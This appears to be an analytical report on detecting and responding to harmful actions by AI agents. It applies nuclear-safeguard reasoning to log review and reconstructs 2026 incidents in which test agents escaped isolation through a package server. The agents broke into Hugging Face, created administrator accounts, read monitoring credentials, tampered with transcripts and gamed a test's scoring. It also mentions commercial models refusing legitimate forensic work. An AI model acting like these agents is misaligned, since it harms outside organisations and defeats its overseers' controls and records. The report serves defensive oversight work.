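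When an agent breaks into another organisation's computers, its own managers cannot repair the harm. They don't control the system, may not know what the agent changed, and depend on the victim to restore it. Unauthorised access is also a crime in many countries, so the break-in is a harm even if the agent changes nothing. Agents broke into outside systems in 2026. A log can help the victim find out what happened, but only a restriction already in place can prevent the entry.

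These classifications rest more on argument than on evidence that they reduce harm. Waghmare and Sufi state that their results do not establish a reduction in real-world harm. Still, the proposals have the same main principle. As *When Agents Act Unwatched* expresses it, the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it requires beforehand.

### Ten reviewers for a thousand agents

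Log review also needs enough readers. Suppose an organisation runs 1,000 agents, each agent logs 60 actions an hour, and a person can read 60 entries an hour. If people are to read a random 1 per cent of the log, they must read 600 entries an hour, which takes ten reviewers.

If one agent commits a single harmful act, the chance that a reviewer reads the entry is 1 per cent. A harmful plan that takes many steps is easier to catch. The chance of missing each step is 0.99, so for a plan with 50 steps the chance that the sample includes at least one is:

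1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39%

| Share of the log read | Reviewers on duty | Chance of reading a single harmful act | Chance of reading at least one of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1% | 39% |
| 6% | 60 | 6% | 95% |
| 95% | 950 | 95% | Over 99% |

If a single act is enough to cause the harm, the organisation would need almost as many reviewers as agents to reach the 95 per cent detection probability that the IAEA's advisory group recommended.

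Even 39 per cent is optimistic, because a reviewer may read an entry without noticing that anything is wrong. If reviewers who read one of the 50 steps notice a problem only half the time, the chance of detection falls to about 22 per cent. Timing also reduces the chance. At 60 actions an hour, the whole plan takes 50 minutes. If the harm becomes final at the last step, and reading and responding take 20 minutes, reviewers can act in time only on the first 30 steps. The chance that the sample includes at least one of those is 26 per cent, before allowing for reviewers who read a step but miss the problem.

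The illustration assumes an ordinary workload. Anthropic's figures of 30,000 agents and a little over 1 billion decisions in August work out to about 45 decisions per agent per hour, if both refer to the same platform. Reading 1 per cent of those decisions would take about 220 people on duty at all times.

Staffing also depends on how many hours a week each person can review. Ten reviewers on duty around the clock provide 1,680 hours of review a week. The median developer in the survey by Newman and colleagues spends 6 to 10 hours a week on code review. If each person contributed 8 hours, the organisation would need 210 people to provide those 1,680 hours and read 1 per cent of what 1,000 agents did.

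Managers could make far better use of the same ten people by having them check irreversible actions before they take effect. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and judged only 0.8 per cent of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the agents in the illustration would take 480 irreversible actions an hour, and eight reviewers could check them all.

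Eight reviewers is probably too few for many organisations. Claude made the ratings, and nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where agents make many small edits that are easy to reverse. A firm whose agents mostly write to customers or move money would have a much higher share of actions that are hard to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi's estimate is much higher. They applied their approval rules to recordings of agents doing test tasks. The 1,209 harmless runs contained 8,761 actions, and the rules would have required a person's approval for 1,904 of them, or about 22 per cent. At that rate the illustrative organisation would need about 217 reviewers. Part of the gap arises because their rules also cover actions that someone can compensate for afterwards.

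The number of reviewers therefore depends heavily on where managers draw the line, and reasonable people draw it differently. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use to operate other software. For 481 of them, they could compare their label with one derived from hints supplied by the tool's maker, and the labels differed for 118 (24.5 per cent). Relying on the makers' hints would have let agents use 20 tools without approval that the researchers thought necessary, and required approval for 41 that they thought didn't need it. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 labels, he agreed with only half, and most of his changes were towards greater caution. He is a co-author and mostly approved ratings that an AI had suggested, so his review is weak evidence about who was right, but it shows that the categories are unsettled.

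Approvals can also become less useful as their number grows. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it work without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40 per cent. Anthropic argues that experienced users are still supervising, because they also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. It considers good oversight to be the ability to intervene when it matters rather than the approval of every action.

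This argument holds for a programmer watching one agent edit files that are easy to restore. It is weaker for a payment, or for a manager of hundreds of agents, who can't interrupt actions that nobody is watching. A sensible compromise is to stop asking for approval of actions that are easy to undo, so that people get few enough requests to read each one properly.

### Revoking access and imposing sanctions

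The greatest difference from nuclear safeguards favours the AI-run organisation, which owns the accounts and computers its agents use. It can revoke an agent's access in seconds without anyone's consent, whereas sanctions against Iran took years. Its reviewers can also read the records at any time, and no agent has a legal right to keep them out, although a state can in practice keep out inspectors.

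Revoking access prevents further acts but doesn't reverse those that have already taken effect. Deciding to revoke access can also take much longer than doing it. Knight Capital's staff could have disconnected their router at any time, but they kept it running while they looked for the fault. A manager who would have to halt thousands of agents, most of them doing useful work, has a similar reason to hesitate. Settling in advance who may stop which agents, and on how much evidence, would shorten the response time more than a faster way to revoke access would.

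The analogy is weakest in accounting. If 8 kg of plutonium leaves a store, inspectors who measure accurately enough will find the shortfall even if nobody recorded the removal. But an agent that copies a customer list leaves the original in place, so an inventory of the files will not reveal the copying. If the log has no entry for it, the organisation may have no other evidence.

Nuclear accountancy is a useful model for an agent's payments and deletions because both change a total that can be checked. A payment reduces the account balance, so the bank's statement provides a check on the agent's log that doesn't depend on the agent. The balance also doesn't have the 1 per cent measurement error of a plutonium plant. Deleting records reduces their count. Accountancy is a poor model for disclosure, which leaves the original records in place.

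Actions are also hard to count in a meaningful way. Eight kilograms of plutonium is the same amount wherever it is, but 100 logged actions might be 100 spelling corrections or 100 messages to customers. An action may matter only in combination with others. Anthropic could study its customers' actions only one at a time, and acknowledged that it could not see how they combined into longer sequences. The IAEA has used the same handful of categories for nuclear material for decades, whereas an organisation may give its agents new tools every week.

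The IAEA's conversion time for plutonium metal did not change between 1983 and 2001, but AI agents may become much faster. If the agents in the illustration worked ten times as fast, the 50-step plan would take 5 minutes instead of 50, and reading 1 per cent of the log would take 100 reviewers. Those reviewers could not prevent the harm however many steps they read, because reading and responding takes 20 minutes.

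Agents are also working for longer between contacts with people. Anthropic found that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They later shortened somewhat, and the median stretch was only about 45 seconds, so this describes the most ambitious uses, not typical ones. METR found that Anthropic develops its models twice as fast as a year ago. This does not mean that individual agents act twice as fast, but new models arrive sooner, and a review interval that was short enough for one model may be too long for the next. Organisations should recalculate their intervals whenever they change the models or tools their agents use.

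### Earlier uses of safeguards as a model for AI

Researchers had already turned to nuclear verification for ideas about AI, mostly for treaties between states. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed non-proliferation agreements, US-Soviet arms limits, and nuclear test bans. He found that the strongest verification system of each kind had no known major failure, while weaker earlier systems had missed serious violations, especially at undeclared nuclear sites. But he counted at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest systems, so their record of success rests on few cases.

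Baker applied these lessons to possible rules on training AI models with large numbers of specialised chips. Inspectors would check mechanisms built into the chips. He thought that, after substantial preparation, the secrecy, cost and legal obstacles would be no worse than those states had overcome in nuclear arms control. He recommended starting with a limited system that governments could strengthen quickly if they later agreed to, as they strengthened nuclear inspections after discovering Iraq's programme.

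Chips are more like plutonium than agents' actions are, because inspectors can count chips and find that some are missing. Baker could therefore apply the accounting methods of nuclear safeguards to chips almost unchanged. His approach also has the same problem with response as nuclear safeguards, because a treaty leaves governments to decide what to do about a violation. An organisation run by AI agents, by contrast, can respond quickly but has little to count. Baker's work is most useful to such an organisation for its emphasis on hidden activity, because agents' logs, like a state's declarations, cover only what passes through the systems that keep them.

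*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of how far AI is automating its own development and whether human oversight can keep pace. This is close to measuring whether detection is fast enough, but an AI company would still need to compare the results with the time to harm for each class of action.

Anthropic has also promised to host outside evaluators within the company. This resembles the IAEA's practice of keeping inspectors permanently at some of the larger plutonium plants, and it could shorten the time before outsiders learn of a problem. Like IAEA inspectors, however, the evaluators depend on those they inspect for access, and the redactions in METR's report show that a company can decide how much of the evaluators' findings the public sees. The IAEA can report a state to the Security Council, but these evaluators have no comparable body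 to turn to unless governments create one.

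## How long the AI incidents of 2026 took to detect and report

AI agents broke into outside computer systems several times in 2026, and enough dates are public to work out how long people took to notice. The table covers four events. The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests AI models.

| Event | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | When outsiders learned | Harm |
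|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Hugging Face could rebuild servers and replace credentials, but not undo the copying of data |
| OpenAI case involving Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in August | 10 September | Depends on what the agent read or changed |
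| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | Anthropic, by 30 July | 30 July | Nobody can undo the entries |
| Malicious code in the UK AI Security Institute's runs | July | A human maintainer, before the code took effect | When the maintainer reviewed the code | None from the rejected code |

OpenAI learned of the Medicare case 44 to 74 days after the act, and the Australian government learned of it 10 to 40 days after that. OpenAI could restrict its own agents as soon as it knew, but only the government could check the portal or warn the people who use it, so the detection lag for those steps was 84 days.

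Anthropic's three breaches took place during misconfigured tests. The earliest happened in April, at least 91 days before the company publicly disclosed them, although the victims may have heard sooner.

In the British case, a maintainer, who looks after a software project and decides which changes to accept, prevented the act by rejecting the malicious code. One rejection doesn't show how often maintainers catch such code. The agents that broke into other organisations' systems didn't face this kind of check, because they needed nobody's approval.

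### Three warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The breach grew out of an OpenAI test of how well two models could find and use security flaws, according to the company's technical report on the incident, published in August. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in isolated environments without direct internet access. The agents could still reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and they learned to use it as a message board and as a route to the internet.

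OpenAI staff saw signs of this three times before 11 July.

| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Agents went on doing both |
| 27 June | An alert about unusual traffic, which responders traced to the test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the server, which had failed | Staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |

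These warnings came 46, 14 and 6 days before the breach, so detection preceded the harmful act, as the Reagan administration had argued it could with plutonium. OpenAI also did not need anyone else's consent to stop its own test. On 27 June its staff read the alert, found the cause and decided to let the test run.

That decision is easier to understand because agents that probe nearby computers during a hacking test may seem to be doing what the test asks, so an alert about them can look like a false alarm. OpenAI also reported that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the message board meant. But its staff knew on 5 July that agents had taken over a server they were only supposed to download from. The rebuilt server went online early on 6 July, and agents had reached the internet again about 47 hours later.

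Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the company as missing and failing to act on several warnings. OpenAI largely concedes this, acknowledging that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### From the first entry to the cut-off

Accounts differ on when the attack began. Hugging Face counts from 9 July, according to the timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). That day, the agents set up a base on computers that a customer of the cloud company Modal was renting. The public learned of Modal's involvement 19 days later, on 28 July. OpenAI counts the compromise of Hugging Face's own production systems from 11 July.

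The next table uses OpenAI's times, except for the last row, which comes from Hugging Face's reconstruction as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since first entry |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain confidential data from a production server | 0 |
| 11 July, 05:04 | Agents share Hugging Face credentials on their message board | 26 minutes |
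| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a production server | 11 hours |
| Around midnight | Agents gain administrator-level access to a group of servers | About 19 hours |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents copy private source code | 44 hours |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cut network access | 58 hours |

The time to irreversible harm was different for each loss. Hugging Face could still cancel the shared credentials, so losing them became harmful only when the agents used them. The copying of the source code could not be undone, and Hugging Face had 44 hours to prevent it. Detection and response took up to 58 hours, which was at most 13 hours too late. Daily reviews with a few hours for the response would have been frequent enough to protect the code, but not to keep the agents from running commands on the servers.

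Hugging Face's monitoring software had detected the attack. According to Anzenna, a security company, the software correctly combined signals from several sources into one alert but did not raise the alert's priority, so it never called the on-call staff. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* adds that the defences blocked many attempts over several days without anyone paying attention. The detection lag continues until someone reads the alert, as it did with the unread emails at Knight Capital. Hugging Face has not said when the alert appeared, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 58 hours were lost because it went unread.

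The attack also fell on a weekend. The agents got in early on Saturday and copied the source code between midnight and 1 a.m. on Monday, both within the 64 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning when Schwartau thought a notification could go unanswered.

Much of the damage was repairable. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets. But the agents had run code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and passed some of the data through public websites, which Hugging Face could not undo.

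### Five and a half hours to start stopping the tests

OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The alert that led to the discovery came six days after the attack ended and was about different agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems. These agents had regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left on the package server.

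The alert arrived at 12:03 on 19 July. OpenAI recorded what happened before responders began stopping the tests:

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 15:59 | Agents take control of the machine beneath their container | 3 hours 56 minutes |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account | 4 hours 45 minutes |
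| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The agents would not have read them if responders had stopped the tests within two hours of the alert. Of the recorded incidents, this is the clearest case of timely detection followed by a slow response.

An organisation can revoke an agent's access in seconds, but only if it knows every account the agent can use, and OpenAI's agents had created accounts of their own. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 message-board storage areas. By 23 July the company thought it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but it found one more copy running and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

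### What the records achieved

Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 events and used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from them in hours. At 60 entries an hour, one person would have needed about 290 hours just to read them. The company first tried commercial AI models, but they refused much of the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so it ran an open model on its own computers instead. An organisation that plans to rely on AI for log review should test beforehand whether its model will refuse the work.

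A complete log can also be hard to read. According to noze, Hugging Face's first scan found only about a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken, because the agents had disguised their traffic. If the company had replaced only the credentials found in that scan, most of the stolen ones would still have worked.

Hugging Face and OpenAI needed each other's records to trace the attack to its source. On 16 July Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and the address of OpenAI's package server appeared in Hugging Face's own investigation. The companies matched this evidence a week after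 the attack ended, and OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July.

The records also helped to explain why the agents behaved as they did. OpenAI reviewed millions of old runs and found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had increased while it was training the research model. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI can use these findings to fix problems before the next test, but the training records existed before July, and reading them then might have prevented the breach.

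METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents joined the attack. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60 per cent of the traffic on the agents' message board concerned the attack. OpenAI therefore had a written record of the agents' plans on its own server while they were carrying them out, but nobody able to respond was reading it.

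Even with such a record, investigators disagreed about the agents' goal. OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for the test's solutions, while METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked. This affects the remedy, since hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents that are trying to learn about the scoring.

### How far the dates can be trusted

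Two companies with different interests kept records of the attack on Hugging Face, and their dates for the attack broadly agree. The dates for what OpenAI's staff knew and did are weaker evidence because they come only from OpenAI. Forlini noted in late July that OpenAI had not yet said when it realised its models were responsible. OpenAI's later report gives the date as 20 July, which is consistent with the earlier press reports.

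METR could not settle this question. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined events between 26 June and 13 July, mostly from 7 July. Their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the later attack on its systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though METR believed that nothing important to its conclusions had been left out without explanation. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected its judgement calls about wording and redactions.

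The agents had also tried to falsify the evidence. METR found small alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, but OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed changed the logs its monitors use. The two statements may refer to different records, but an organisation can't safely assume that an agent's transcript is accurate, so it needs a second record that the agent cannot write to. METR's analysis is also somewhat uncertain, because the volume of data forced it to rely heavily on AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

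Four events are too few to estimate a typical lag. Most happened in tests, where companies may remove safeguards and set unusually hard tasks, so break-ins may be more common there than in ordinary use. Detection may also be slower in tests, since OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning had concentrated on employees' coding agents rather than on research. On the other hand, leaving out incidents that nobody has noticed makes the average lag look too short.

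The Decoder reported METR's view that a full independent investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The fuller account of the Hugging Face breach came on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. It also described how agents had used exposed credentials to create files and programs on Hugging Face's platform on 26 May, 92 days before the account came out. OpenAI doesn't link this act to the July breach.

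### A page within 30 minutes

Both companies have since tried to shorten the lag. Hugging Face now wants a serious signal to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI has expanded its automated monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying finding. If those staff cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers.

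The second half hour may matter more than the first. On 27 June the staff kept the test running because they found no reason to stop it, whereas the new rule would require a reason to continue. This will stop more harmless work, but OpenAI can accept that because it can restart a paused test.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. If the alert had come 24 hours beforehand and the response had taken the full half hour, the agents would have been stopped 23.5 hours before they entered Hugging Face. But the claim doesn't show whether the break-in at Modal's customer, two days earlier, would also have been stopped. OpenAI also tested the monitoring on a past case, when it already knew what to look for, and gave no figure for how often it raises false alarms.

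One hour is still too slow for the fastest steps, since the agents took only 26 minutes after the first entry to share working credentials. OpenAI's products have a stricter safeguard, in which another model reviews actions that need special permission before they take effect. OpenAI had not used this reviewer in the tests, but when it ran the reviewer on records from the incident in preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

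OpenAI could not have run the test with all of its customer safeguards on, because some of them block hacking tasks altogether. A check on actions that leave the test environment would not have blocked the test.

Anzenna concluded from Hugging Face's defences that restrictions held, while controls that depended on someone noticing or judging something failed. Its own list of controls only partly supports this. It counted five failures among nine controls, but only one was an unanswered alert. Most of the others were faulty or missing restrictions, such as a single credential that opened several groups of servers. Each restriction that held also closed only one route, and the agents looked for another. The restrictions prevented some harm, but Hugging Face still needed detection to cover the gaps between them.

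### Legal deadlines for logs and reports

Lawmakers have set how long logs must be kept and how soon incidents must be reported. The EU AI Act's logging rules cover high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and critical infrastructure. A 2026 amendment, the Omnibus, postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for most uses the Act lists as high-risk and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the most capable models. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

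| Legal duty | Deadline | Use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12: high-risk systems must record events automatically | Throughout the system's life | Informs, unless someone reads the log in time |
| Articles 19 and 26: suppliers and users of the systems keep the logs | At least six months | Informs afterwards |
| Article 26: users suspend a system that may present a risk | Without undue delay | Can stop a continuing harm |
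| Article 73: suppliers report serious incidents | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Mostly informs afterwards |
| SB 53: developers report critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The 24-hour report can help limit harm |
| RAISE Act: developers report safety incidents | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | Can warn others if the danger continues |

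The six-month minimum for keeping logs is long enough for all the delays described here. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the record of 18 June before OpenAI learned of the Medicare case in August. But keeping a log does not limit the detection lag, because Articles 12 and 19 do not require anyone to read it at set intervals. Article 26 comes closer to the general rule. It requires the organisation using a system to monitor it, and to suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, but it sets no deadline in hours.

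The reporting deadlines start only when the company knows. Applied to the three dates on which OpenAI's staff learned something important, they would have expired as follows:

| What OpenAI learned | 24 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: agents are misusing the server | 28 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July: agents have taken it over | 6 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: agents probably attacked Hugging Face | 21 July | 23 July | 4 August |

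The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. A 72-hour deadline counted from either of the first two dates would have produced a report before then, while a 15-day deadline would have expired after the break-in had begun. An early report could have prevented harm only if its reader had acted on it. The officials who receive such reports can't switch off a company's test, and OpenAI already knew everything the report would have contained. Hugging Face was the outsider who most needed a warning, but under SB 53 the reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it found the link and a week after the attack had ended.

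Probably none of these deadlines applied to the breach. SB 53 mostly covers incidents that cause death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU AI Act exempts research and testing on systems that are not yet on the market, but its Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. GPT-5.6 Sol went on the market that month, but the research model that did most of the damage was never meant for release.

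In the Medicare case, a 15-day deadline would have expired between 16 August and 15 September, depending on the day in August when OpenAI found out. The report of 10 September might have been on time, even though it came 84 days after the act. A shorter deadline could have brought the report forward by a few weeks at most, because at least six weeks had passed before OpenAI knew there was anything to report.
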